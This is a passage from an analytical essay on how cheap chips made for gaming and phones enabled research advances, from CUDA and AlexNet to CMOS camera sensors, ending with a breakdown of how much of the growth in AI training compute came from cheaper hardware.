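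Nvidia made such work much easier with CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs, announced in 2006 and released in 2007. Ian Buck, who led CUDA's development, had developed a forerunner called Brook as a doctoral student at Stanford. Nvidia built support for CUDA into its gaming chips, which made them more expensive to produce, although few gamers had any use for it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a 2023 speech that CUDA had hurt profits for years and that shareholders had been sceptical.

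CUDA was a deliberate bet by Nvidia on a market that hardly existed, so it is evidence that profit motivates research. But the researchers who responded to the incentive were chip engineers, and Nvidia mostly had in mind customers who ran scientific simulations or processed images. The bet also depended on scale. Because CUDA came with ordinary gaming cards, a student could buy a parallel computer in a shop for a few hundred dollars. A separate chip for scientists would have had to recover its design cost from a tiny market, as Lisp machines had to.

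University researchers soon used CUDA for larger networks. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core processor, cutting several weeks of work to about a day. Faster results change how people do research as well as how much they can do, since someone who waits three weeks for each result can try only about seventeen ideas a year.

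AlexNet followed in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which had launched at about $500 each. Training the network's 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, which gave programs five guesses at what each photograph showed, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

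The three researchers wrote that the main limits on the network's size were their GPUs' memory and how long they were willing to spend training it. They expected faster GPUs and larger datasets to improve the results. This is strong evidence that cheap chips mattered to the start of the acceleration. The incentives at Toronto were the usual academic ones, and Google hired the three only in 2013, after they had won.

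Chips were not enough by themselves. The Toronto group also used newer training methods and ImageNet, a collection of photographs from another university project. These help explain the timing. In 2006, the full contest dataset did not exist yet, and a $599 card could do about a fifth as many calculations per dollar as the later GTX 580. CUDA mattered too, but probably less than its reputation suggests. ATI released its own tools for general programming in 2006, and researchers had already programmed graphics cards without either company's tools. Without CUDA, something like AlexNet would probably have come a few years later than it did.

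A comparison in Hooker separates the effect of chips from the effect of employers more directly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a team led from Stanford did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs, by Hooker's count. The team, Coates and colleagues, reported using three machines with four gaming GPUs each, so that count looks too low, but twelve gaming cards still cost only a few thousand dollars. The Stanford-led team had more suitable chips, although Google had the commercial incentives and the larger budget. This is an imperfect comparison between a company and a university, because the second team knew the task was possible and Andrew Ng worked on both projects. But it shows how much the choice of chip could matter to people with similar skills.

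### The hardware lottery

The methods behind AlexNet were much older than the chips it ran on. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a network, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 researchers combined it with convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to. Hooker calls the wait that followed "the lost decades" and blames it largely on hardware. Ordinary processors handled instructions mostly one after another and spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory.

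Some engineers built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. The chips had no consumer market to fund repeated improvements, and the projects were short-lived. Software also put neural networks at a disadvantage, because Lisp and Prolog suited programs made of logical rules, and researchers mostly had to write neural networks in lower-level languages. In Hooker's terms, neural networks lost the hardware lottery for decades, then won it when gamers created a market for suitable chips.

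The argument is persuasive about neural networks but hard to test in general. Hooker admits that it is difficult to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We hear about neural networks because they eventually succeeded, and there may be many failed ideas that would not have worked on any hardware. Hooker also gives little credit to the researchers who kept working on neural networks for decades with poor hardware. Without their work, there might have been no neural network ready to run on a gaming card in 2012.

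Research also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct the design of hardware, and recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, partly to create a market for them. NASA similarly helped create a market for integrated circuits, but it could order 200,000 of them. A university group that writes a program for a chip not yet on sale has much less influence on a manufacturer.

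Since AlexNet, chip makers have increasingly designed chips for the methods that succeeded. Hooker writes that a new chip is worth making only if its intended use will last more than three years, so designers prefer established methods with known customers. Capsule networks, which some researchers proposed as a better way to recognise objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* raises the same worry about transformers, the design behind most current language models, because chips made to suit them could put rival methods at a disadvantage.

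Such an advantage may now last longer than it did in the 1980s. By the earlier formula, a tenfold lead lasted five years when ordinary processors doubled in speed every 18 months, but it lasts almost seventeen if they take five years to double. Someone whose idea runs badly on today's AI chips therefore can't count on ordinary processors to catch up, as Sun's computers did with Lisp machines within a few years.

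## Camera sensors: from laboratories to phones

In the 2016 exchange, Chris thought phones would soon do to cameras what games chips had done to Silicon Graphics. The blog's author replied that camera research had left universities long before. If so, cameras are another case in which production grew enormously without a change in who employed the researchers. The growth in production is easy to confirm, but the claim about research is only partly right, because the sensor in nearly every camera today derives from work at a NASA laboratory run by a university.

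### How CCD and CMOS sensors read out light

An image sensor is the chip in a camera that turns light into an electrical signal. Its surface is a grid of pixels. Light that hits a pixel frees electrons in the silicon, and the pixel collects them during the exposure. The sensor then measures how many electrons each pixel holds.

In a charge-coupled device (CCD), the electrons move from pixel to pixel until they reach an amplifier at the edge of the chip, which measures one pixel's worth at a time. A modern CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) sensor, which uses the standard technology for computer chips, has an amplifier in every pixel. Fossum (2013), in *Camera-on-a-Chip*, compares reading out a sensor to measuring rainfall over a football field covered with people holding buckets. In a CCD, the people pass the water from bucket to bucket to one corner, where somebody measures it.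 With CMOS, each person measures their own bucket and phones in the result.

A CCD moves electrons from pixel to pixel to read out an image, so it works only if almost none are lost at each move. In a 6-megapixel CCD, some electrons make about 17,000 moves. If 99.9999% of them survive each move, 98.3% reach the output (0.999999^17,000), compared with only 18% if 99.99% survive each move.

To get such small losses, manufacturers had to put the CCD's electrodes extremely close together, usually by building them in three overlapping layers. A short circuit between layers could ruin the chip. Fossum, Teranishi and Theuwissen (2024), in *Digital Image Sensor Evolution and New Frontiers*, add that CCDs were made in low volumes, which reduced yields and spread the cost of the equipment over fewer chips. Moving the electrons also takes a lot of power. In one of their examples, it uses 0.072 joules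 per picture, or about 2.2 watts at 30 pictures a second.

A CMOS sensor doesn't have to move each pixel's charge a long way across the chip, so an ordinary chip factory can make a basic one. The same chip can also hold most of the camera's other electronics, including the converter that turns voltages into digital numbers.

According to *There's More to the Picture Than Meets the Eye* (Theuwissen, 2021), good pictures soon needed a dedicated process rather than an ordinary one, with less current leakage, deeper light-collecting regions, colour filters and tiny lenses. But this process is still compatible with CMOS, so sensor makers can adapt methods that other chip makers have already developed. Their processes have trailed the most advanced ones by about a decade. Some companies have converted DRAM factories to make sensors.

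### From memory research to camcorders

Willard Boyle and George Smith invented the charge-coupled device (CCD) in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. They were looking for a semiconductor version of bubble memory, which stores data in small magnetic regions. Others at Bell Labs, including Michael Tompsett, soon developed the CCD into an image sensor. AT&T paid for this research, but demand for cameras had little to do with the original idea.

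Demand for cameras mattered much more in the next stage, which took place in Japan. Theuwissen says it took more than ten years to develop a reliable process for making CCDs. According to ProVideo Coalition (2021), Sony introduced a CCD sensor in 1978, and a camera that used it showed passengers on a Japanese airliner the take-off and landing. Sony's first consumer camcorder with a CCD came only in 1985. Like the drug companies in Acemoglu and Linn's study, Sony was paying for research years before it could expect many sales.

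Company researchers also made one of the most important later inventions. In 1980 Nobukazu Teranishi and colleagues at the electronics company NEC invented the pinned photodiode, a light-collecting region that releases all its electrons when the sensor reads it. Any electrons left behind would leave a faint trace of the previous picture in the next one. Almost all image sensors now use this design.

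The market was still small by later standards. According to Fossum, people in the industry at the end of the 1980s considered it a strong success to sell a million CCDs a year.

### A smaller camera for spacecraft

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs for NASA, wanted better cameras for planetary missions. The two CCD cameras on the Cassini probe to Saturn weighed 57 kilograms together and used 45 watts. Radiation in space also damaged CCDs, making them lose more electrons each time they moved charge from one pixel to the next. In 1992 NASA's new head, Dan Goldin, began calling for "faster, better, cheaper" missions, and JPL set out to make a camera smaller than a coffee cup.

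Fossum had moved to JPL from Columbia University in 1990, and two of his doctoral students joined him. He proposed using JPL's own chip laboratory to study sensors with an amplifier in each pixel, but managers refused because of the cost. The group instead used MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California that put many customers' designs on the same wafer. The group paid for some of the early work with money from a DARPA project on low-power electronics, and had working chips by April 1993.

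In this design, the sensor measures the voltage of the amplifier inside each pixel with no signal, then moves the pixel's electrons a short distance to the amplifier and measures the voltage again. Subtracting the first measurement from the second removes much of the noise and most of the differences between amplifiers.

Peter Noble at the British company Plessey had worked on amplifiers inside pixels in 1968, but the transistors of the time were too unstable. They also remained too large for many years, because each pixel needed several (El Gamal and Eltoukhy, 2005). Makers of computer and memory chips solved both problems while serving their own customers. In this case, economies of scale in one industry made research in another possible. JPL could try its idea cheaply because other people were buying so many ordinary chips, much as AlexNet's designers could use graphics cards made for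 gamers.

Around the time NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) was developing CMOS sensors, researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Linköping University in Sweden were also developing them, for cheap single-chip cameras. Both groups started companies. Their simpler sensors suited toys and factory inspection, while JPL was trying to match the CCD's picture quality. Fossum and colleagues think the European and American researchers were probably unaware of each other. CMOS cameras would therefore probably have appeared without NASA, though their pictures might have stayed poor for longer.

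Many specialists disliked the new sensor. Fossum says JPL's CCD group tried to stop the project and later steered scientists away from the technology. At a workshop in June 1993, only a few people in the audience thought the sensor was worth exploring. Fossum has an interest in this story, as the lead inventor and a founder of a company that sold the sensors. But NASA did not start using the sensors in science missions until 15 to 20 years after the invention, even though it had paid for much of the development.

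Large companies also missed the opportunity. AT&T developed sensors with JPL but lost momentum when it reorganised. Intel decided not to enter the market. Kodak and JPL made the first CMOS sensor with a pinned photodiode in 1995, but Kodak failed to build a lasting business on it. Fossum blames this on Kodak's attachment to film, and companies do have an incentive to protect their existing products as well as to sell good ones.

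Fossum and his co-inventor Sabrina Kemeny founded Photobit in 1995, partly because the established companies were moving slowly. Photobit sold sensors for webcams and by 2000 was taking camera phones seriously, but competition pushed prices down quickly and its main business was not yet profitable. Most of its shareholders wanted to sell the company, and at the end of 2001 Micron, a DRAM manufacturer with advanced factories, bought its assets. When camera phone sales grew rapidly a few years later, Micron became the world's largest supplier of image sensors for a time.

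### From millions of sensors to billions

Manufacturers shipped more than 230 million image sensors in 2004, according to El Gamal and Eltoukhy. Theuwissen gives 6.3 billion for 2020, about 27 times as many. Phones account for most of the growth. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone CIS Shipments Climb 2% YoY in 2024* (2025) counts 4.4 billion smartphone sensors in 2024, an average of 3.7 cameras per phone.

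Sensor prices also fell. In 1994 a CCD cost about $50 per megapixel (a million pixels), and the JPL group predicted that CMOS could lower this to $10. By 2013, Fossum reports, the price was about $1. That is a fiftyfold drop in 19 years, or about 19% a year. Competition from CMOS also pushed down the price of CCDs.

Higher volume can't explain the whole drop in price. Chip prices usually fall about 20% with each doubling of total output. At that rate, a fiftyfold fall would take more than 17 doublings, or about 190,000 times as many sensors. Even if total output rose a thousandfold between 1994 and 2013, which is probably an overestimate, prices would have fallen only about ninefold.

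Smaller pixels probably account for much of the rest. Pixels 5.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide were standard for a long time. Halving the width fits four times as many pixels into the same area of silicon. Theuwissen finds that pixels shrank at about the same pace as the smallest features in the most advanced chips. Sensor makers therefore benefited from research funded by the much larger market for memory and other chips.

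Between 2010 and 2019, unit sales of CMOS sensors grew by 15.2% a year and revenue grew by 16.9%, so the average price rose by about 1.5% a year. Annual output grew about 3.6-fold, or 1.8 doublings. If total output had grown equally fast, a 20% learning rate would have cut the price of an unchanged sensor by about a third. But phone makers bought better sensors instead of cheaper ones, and they still do. TechInsights' *Market Data* (2025) attributes a recent rise in the average price of phone sensors to demand for larger, higher-resolution models. Manufacturers may also have kept some of the savings as profit. Sony took about half of all CMOS sensor revenue in 2025 (Knoll, 2026, *Sony Extends its Leading Position as China Overtakes South Korea*).

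Sharing an industry with memory chips also has a disadvantage. Knoll reports that AI companies' demand for memory is pushing up memory prices and could make sensors more expensive, because sensors and memory both need wafers and many camera chips include memory. The South Korean company SK Hynix has been moving resources from sensors back to memory.

Total shipments of dedicated cameras, by contrast, fell from a peak of 121.46 million in 2010 to 7.87 million by 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026). These figures come from the trade association CIPA, which counts shipments by Japanese companies, including nearly all the major camera makers. The table's split by type combines PetaPixel's figures with CIPA numbers from Statista.

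| Year | Cameras with built-in lenses (millions) | Cameras with interchangeable lenses (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | almost 109 | about 13 |
| 2023 | 1.7 | about 6 |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 7.0 |

Japan's economy ministry blames smartphones for the digital camera industry's long slump, according to PetaPixel's *Japanese Government Says the Digital Camera Industry Is In Recovery* (2026). The table supports this explanation, since shipments of built-in-lens cameras, which casual photographers mostly bought, fell by 98% between 2010 and 2023, while shipments of interchangeable-lens cameras fell by about half.

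The recovery has been small so far. Companies shipped 4.35 million cameras in the first half of 2026, 0.5% more than a year earlier, according to Digital Camera World's *Halfway through 2026, the latest numbers from Japan* (2026). In 2024, manufacturers shipped more than 500 phone sensors for every dedicated camera.

Chris was therefore right about cheap cameras, but less so about expensive ones. A full-frame sensor, the size of a frame of 35-millimetre film, covers 864 square millimetres. A 48-megapixel phone sensor with pixels 0.8 micrometres wide covers about 31. The full-frame sensor uses about 28 times as much silicon, and selling more phones does little to change that ratio. The full-frame sensor is also too large for the usual chip-printing machines to expose at once, so manufacturers print it in sections.

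### Which improvements came from phones?

Several improvements credited to the phone industry began elsewhere. CMOS sensors were in expensive cameras before most phones used them. Canon's EOS-1Ds of 2002 had an 11-megapixel full-frame CMOS sensor, as PetaPixel's *The 60-Year History of Digital Image Sensors As Told By Those Involved* notes. The first camera phones mostly used CCDs, according to Powell's 2003 article *CMOS Sensors Expand Their Universe*. Phones then switched to CMOS sensors because they were cheaper and the devices had to be small.

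JPL's researchers also put the digital converter on the sensor chip before camera phones existed. Experts in Japan and the United States had thought this was a bad idea, partly because the converter could add heat and electrical noise. Some of JPL's designs gave each column of pixels its own converter. Hundreds of slow converters working at the same time use less power than one very fast one. Most CMOS sensors still have column converters, which help cameras shoot high-resolution video.

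In an ordinary CMOS sensor, the metal wiring sits above the silicon and blocks some of the light. Manufacturers make a back-illuminated sensor by turning the wafer over, attaching it to a second wafer for support, and removing most of the silicon, so that light can enter from the side without wiring. Makers of scientific CCDs already did this in small numbers and at high cost.

Sony began working on a CMOS version in 2002 and needed seven years to make it commercially viable. The method came from scientific cameras, and the first consumer products to use Sony's version were camcorders. Sony introduced a sensor for phones in 2010. The method was much more valuable in phones because their tiny pixels had little light to lose. Phones also gave manufacturers a reason to make these sensors in enormous numbers.

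The case that phones drove development is stronger for stacked sensors. These have the pixels on one wafer and the processing circuits on another underneath, so the manufacturer can use the best process for each and keep the chip small. In 1984 Fossum described stacking a CCD on a logic chip, and in 1990 other researchers proposed a CMOS version, but manufacturers couldn't yet join the wafers well enough. A small team at Sony started work on stacking in 2008, and the company began shipping stacked sensors in 2012, with phones as the main market. Larger cameras and industrial cameras adopted stacking later.

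Scientific sensors once drove advances in consumer products, but by 2019 high-volume CMOS sensors were driving both markets, according to Suraj Bhaskaran, a senior engineering manager at the laboratory-equipment company Thermo Fisher Scientific. This is one manager's impression, but it fits the history of back-illumination, which began in expensive scientific CCDs and returned to science as part of a mass-market manufacturing process.

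For example, in 2017 Fossum's group at Dartmouth College reported a million-pixel sensor that could count individual particles of light. It ran at 1,000 pictures a second and needed only about 0.02 watts. It was made with a nearly standard process for stacked, back-illuminated sensors, which a university laboratory could never have paid to develop itself.

### The peace dividend of the smartphone wars

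Chris Anderson, a drone entrepreneur and former editor of *Wired*, called this kind of benefit "the peace dividend of the smartphone wars". A peace dividend is the money a country saves when it no longer has to fight. In the smartphone wars, phone companies compete for customers, and everyone else gets cheap, excellent parts. *I write for Vox on smartphones and Shenzhen* (Wang, 2016) traces the phrase to an article Anderson wrote about drones, and extends the argument to satellites, cars and virtual-reality headsets.

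The idea works best for products that can use a phone sensor with few changes. A small drone, like a phone, needs a light camera that uses little power, so its maker can buy a phone sensor without paying for the original design.

Car cameras benefit less from the scale of phone production because they need different sensors. A driver-assistance system may have to see a dark tunnel and bright sunlight at the same time, so its sensor needs to handle a brightness ratio of about a million to one, while ordinary consumer sensors manage between 10,000 and 32,000 to one. Car sensors also have to cope with LED traffic lights, which flicker too fast for people to notice but can look switched off in a short exposure. STMicroelectronics designed a sensor with two light-collecting regions per pixel to solve both problems. Car companies can benefit from the factories and methods that phone sales paid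 for, but somebody still has to pay for a separate design. The industry can afford one because it ships so many car cameras, more than 250 million in 2024 according to Yole Group's *Camera modules reimagined*.

The phrase also combines economies of scale with the market-size effect. Wang gives most of the credit to smartphone research and development, which made many chips "really good and cheap". Companies paid for that research because they expected to sell many phones. We can't tell from a drone camera's low price how much of the saving came from making billions of sensors and how much came from the engineers that phone sales paid for.

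### What phone sensors can't do

Some users need sensors that phones don't use. Infrared astronomers, for example, need light-detecting materials other than silicon, which doesn't respond to most infrared light. Powell describes a 4.2-megapixel infrared array, based on CMOS technology, that its maker delivered to a University of Hawaii research programme in 2000. Astronomers were benefiting from ordinary chip technology well before phone cameras sold in large numbers.

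Dentists also got CMOS sensors without waiting for phones. In 1994 David Schick, who had just founded a three-person company, contacted JPL about replacing dental X-ray film with a CMOS sensor. By 2012 more than 60% of American dental offices used the technology. Dentists valued the sensor enough to support a separate product at much lower volumes than phones need.

Tiny pixels have limits too. Light arrives at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, the number typically varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is 10% with 100 electrons and 1% with 10,000, which Theuwissen considers good enough for a decent consumer photograph. A pixel needs to be about 0.8 micrometres wide to hold 10,000 electrons. Phones can hide some of this noise by combining several pictures, but that is less useful to a scientist who needs to measure one faint, brief flash.

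Many astronomers preferred CCDs for visible light long after phones had switched to CMOS. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, has 189 CCDs in its main camera. Powell correctly expected in 2003 that CCDs would keep some high-performance uses, although CMOS has since taken over more of scientific imaging.

The success of phone sensors has also made CCDs harder to get. Sony stopped investing in more CCD capacity in 2004 and announced the end of production in 2015. Bhaskaran said in 2019 that finding a supplier was becoming a problem for some uses. Specialist manufacturers such as Teledyne still make CCDs, but fewer customers share the cost of keeping a production line open. Economies of scale can leave a specialist worse off if the mass market moves to a different technology.

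### Did camera research leave universities long ago?

The 2016 reply was broadly right about cameras as products, which companies such as Kodak had been designing since the nineteenth century. It also fits the history of the CCD, which was invented at Bell Labs, a company laboratory, and improved by Japanese camcorder makers. But Bell Labs scientists had more academic freedom than most company researchers, because AT&T had a regulated telephone monopoly and could support research with no obvious product.

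The reply is wrong about CMOS sensors. Two universities and JPL did much of the early work around 1990, and JPL's group came largely from Columbia. Several of the group's members moved to Photobit between 1995 and 1996, shortly before phone cameras became a large market. They left publicly funded research for a company, the kind of change Hall thought was important, so the early history of CMOS sensors doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

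The period after about 2004 gives better evidence of the effect of market size, because companies such as Micron, Sony and Samsung were already doing most of the development. Annual output grew about 27-fold by 2020, and sensors improved enormously without another large move of researchers out of universities. This supports the idea that a large market can keep a technology improving. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from manufacturing at scale, because sensor sales also paid for research such as Sony's seven years of work on back-illumination.

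We also can't conclude from camera sensors that incentives are unimportant. If researchers' incentives hardly changed after 2004, we don't know whether sensors would have improved more slowly under academic incentives. They might have, since few professors could have kept a team on a manufacturing problem for seven years.

The best evidence about incentives comes from JPL, where publicly employed researchers had a practical reason to make a camera smaller. Like the teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, they were trying to make something work, and they could do this without joining a company. But they had to start a company to get their sensor into large-scale production, after JPL's CCD specialists had resisted it and several big companies had failed to do much with it.

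## How much of AI's growth came from cheaper chips

It was impossible to say how much of the improvement in camera sensors came from making them in huge numbers. Researchers can calculate more exactly how much of AI's growth came from cheaper chips, because training compute is the product of a few quantities they have measured. This calculation doesn't explain why companies bought so many chips.

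### Dividing up the growth

The compute C in a training run is roughly

C = H × P × T

H is the value of the chips in dollars, P is their price-performance in calculations per second per dollar, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the actual number of calculations is some fraction of H × P × T.

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add up only as logarithms:

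ln(growth in C) = ln(growth in H) + ln(growth in P) + ln(growth in T)

The share of the growth that comes from cheaper chips is therefore

share = ln(growth in P) / ln(growth in C)

If training compute grows 5x a year and chip price-performance grows 1.4x, cheaper chips account for about 21% of the growth in compute, measured in logarithms (ln 1.4 / ln 5, or 0.34/1.61). The calculation uses logarithms because growth factors multiply. Dividing 1.4 by 5 directly would give 28%, but the same method would attribute 20% of the growth to a factor that never changed, since its growth factor would be 1 and 1/5 is 20%.

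According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of regularly updated estimates, compute for the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and chip price-performance has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. At these rates, cheaper chips account for 25% of the growth. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, which combined with the 1.49x improvement in price-performance implies that compute grew about 5.2x a year, close to the 5x estimate.

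The cost of a training run depends on its length as well as on the number of chips, because using the same chips for twice as long uses up twice as much of their working life. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, found that training runs got 1.53x longer each year. In the table, growth in the value of the chips is the growth in cost that remains after accounting for longer runs.

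| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.49x | 25% |
| Length of training | 1.53x | 26% |
| Value of chips used | 2.19x | 49% |

The shares are approximate because the table combines trends that start in 2018, 2020 and 2023. The 90% interval for price-performance is 1.36x to 1.66x, which alone puts the share from cheaper chips between 19% and 31%. An older estimate of the share is somewhat higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs rose 2.6x a year, based on cloud rental prices for chips. Compute was growing about 4x a year at the time, so cheaper computing accounted for about 31% of the growth. But the interval for costs was 2.1x to 3.2x, so the share could have been from 16% to 46%.

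A 25% share means that if chips had stopped getting cheaper five years ago and companies had spent the same amounts anyway, the largest models would be about 15 months behind where they are. The companies' money would now buy about a seventh as much compute (1.49^5 ≈ 7.3), and compute grows sevenfold in about 15 months.

Chips' share of the growth also depends on how fast the other factors grow. Training runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, so training time can't keep growing for long. The computing power companies put into their largest runs has been growing about 2.4x a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and chips kept improving at 1.49x a year, chips' share would rise to 46%.

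### Speed per chip and speed per dollar

The analysis of 63 models didn't use prices. It split the growth into speed per chip (1.41x a year), number of chips (1.69x) and length of training (1.53x), which gives shares of about 27%, 41% and 33%. The 27% can't be read as the contribution of cheaper chips, because a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much doesn't make computing any cheaper.

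In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on both the speed and the price of 102 GPUs that Nvidia sold for data centres, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each measure. The table gives their growth rates, from which I calculated the doubling times in the last three rows.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
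|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |

AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because they take less space and time than longer ones. With 16-bit numbers, GPU speed grew by 62% a year but price grew by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by only 41% (1.62/1.15 ≈ 1.41). For the fastest GPU of each year, speed grew by 69% and price by 23%, so speed per dollar grew by roughly 38%. Companies that always buy the fastest chip therefore get faster progress per chip than other buyers but slightly slower progress per dollar.

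Memory has improved much more slowly. Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between memory and the processor, and even a fast processor has to wait when it runs out of data. Nvidia's switch to high-bandwidth memory in 2016 helped, but this memory is expensive, so bandwidth per dollar still takes about nine years to double. For work that depends mainly on moving data, computing has become cheaper far more slowly than the 41% rate.

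Earlier studies by Epoch AI found that speed per dollar grew only 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch's sample of 170 devices, which gave a lot of weight to chips that few people used. Epoch also tracked tensor cores separately from the rest of the chip. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices very quickly, and Nvidia has included them since 2017. Combining the two, as Del Sozzo and colleagues do, makes more sense because a buyer who trains neural networks will use whichever is faster.

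Epoch AI used yet another method to get the newer 49% figure. It divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This gives more weight to chips that sold more. A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

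If compute grows 5x a year, estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 30%, 41% or 49% a year imply that cheaper chips account for 16%, 21% or 25% of that growth. All three estimates use theoretical top speeds, which chips seldom reach in practice. Prices are also uncertain, because large buyers negotiate in private and Nvidia usually publishes no official price. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar figures.

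A much higher estimate is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which holds that AI chips became 1,000 times as fast between 2016 and 2024, or 138% faster each year. But the 2016 speed is for 16-bit numbers and the 2024 speed is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so this accounts for a factor of four. The 2024 speed also depends on half of the numbers being zeros that the chip can skip, which accounts for another factor of two. Chip makers can't repeat these gains indefinitely, because 4-bit numbers can't be shortened much further.

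### More chips or better chips?

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report by 75 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that compute had grown mainly because companies used more GPUs rather than better ones. Its evidence was that training compute had grown about 4x a year since 2010, while price-performance and energy efficiency had improved by roughly 30% a year. With those numbers, better chips account for 19% of the growth.

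However, the same passage includes a further improvement of 10x to 100x from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Spreading that over the 14 years from 2010 raises the share to between 31% and 43%. This doesn't quite fit with another figure in the report, 50- to 200-fold growth in compute per dollar over fifteen years. Growth of 30% a year would already produce a 51-fold increase in that time, which leaves little room for the extra 10x to 100x. Still, even the highest share leaves more than half of the growth to other causes.

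Those other causes include longer training as well as more chips. In Epoch's breakdown, the number of chips was the largest factor, at about two-fifths of the growth, and longer training accounted for another third. The 2024 report's broader claim that higher spending was the main driver is easier to defend because it covers both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the estimated growth of training compute to about 5x a year. If chips are still improving at the same rate as before, they account for a smaller share of that growth. The report's chapter on the years to 2030 also considers whether companies can keep paying for it. The largest training runs already cost around $500 million each, and the report expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. It says the growth of training compute would slow substantially if revenue disappointed and companies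 cut back. This supports the 2024 conclusion. Even if spending on training runs held steady, compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

Company plans look similar. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If each dollar also buys 49% more compute, OpenAI's compute will grow about 4.5-fold, and cheaper chips will account for 27% of that growth. The share is a little larger for the whole industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, and a 49% yearly gain in price-performance would account for a third of that growth.

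### Better algorithms

AI can also improve without more compute if its algorithms become more efficient. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has twice the algorithmic efficiency. Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount an older method would have needed for the same result.

Efficiency is much harder to measure than price-performance, because somebody has to decide which models perform equally well. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that

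score = σ(α × (K − D))

where K is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if nobody has given them the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

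By this measure, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improved. Their estimates were higher than those of earlier studies, but broadly consistent with them.

GPT-5 shows why such estimates are difficult. At its "high" setting, it scores 2.65 on this scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about a year's progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5. But GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, can work through a problem at length before it answers, so some of the compute has moved from training the model to running it. The higher score is therefore not purely a gain in efficiency.

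*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of efficiency. I converted those in the first two rows from halving times, such as the estimate that the compute a language model needs halves every 8.4 months.

| What researchers held fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
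| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |

The central estimates are close together, but the intervals are very wide. At the low end of the last interval, efficiency improves about as fast as chips do, and at the high end it improves faster than training compute grows. The 2024 safety report gave a range of 1.5x to 3x a year, and the 2026 edition gives 2x to 6x.

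*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price customers pay for a given level of benchmark performance had fallen 5x to 10x a year for the best models. That fall reflects cheaper chips and changes in how much AI companies charge, as well as better algorithms. To get closer to the effect of algorithms alone, the paper's GPQA estimate of 3.2x uses only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

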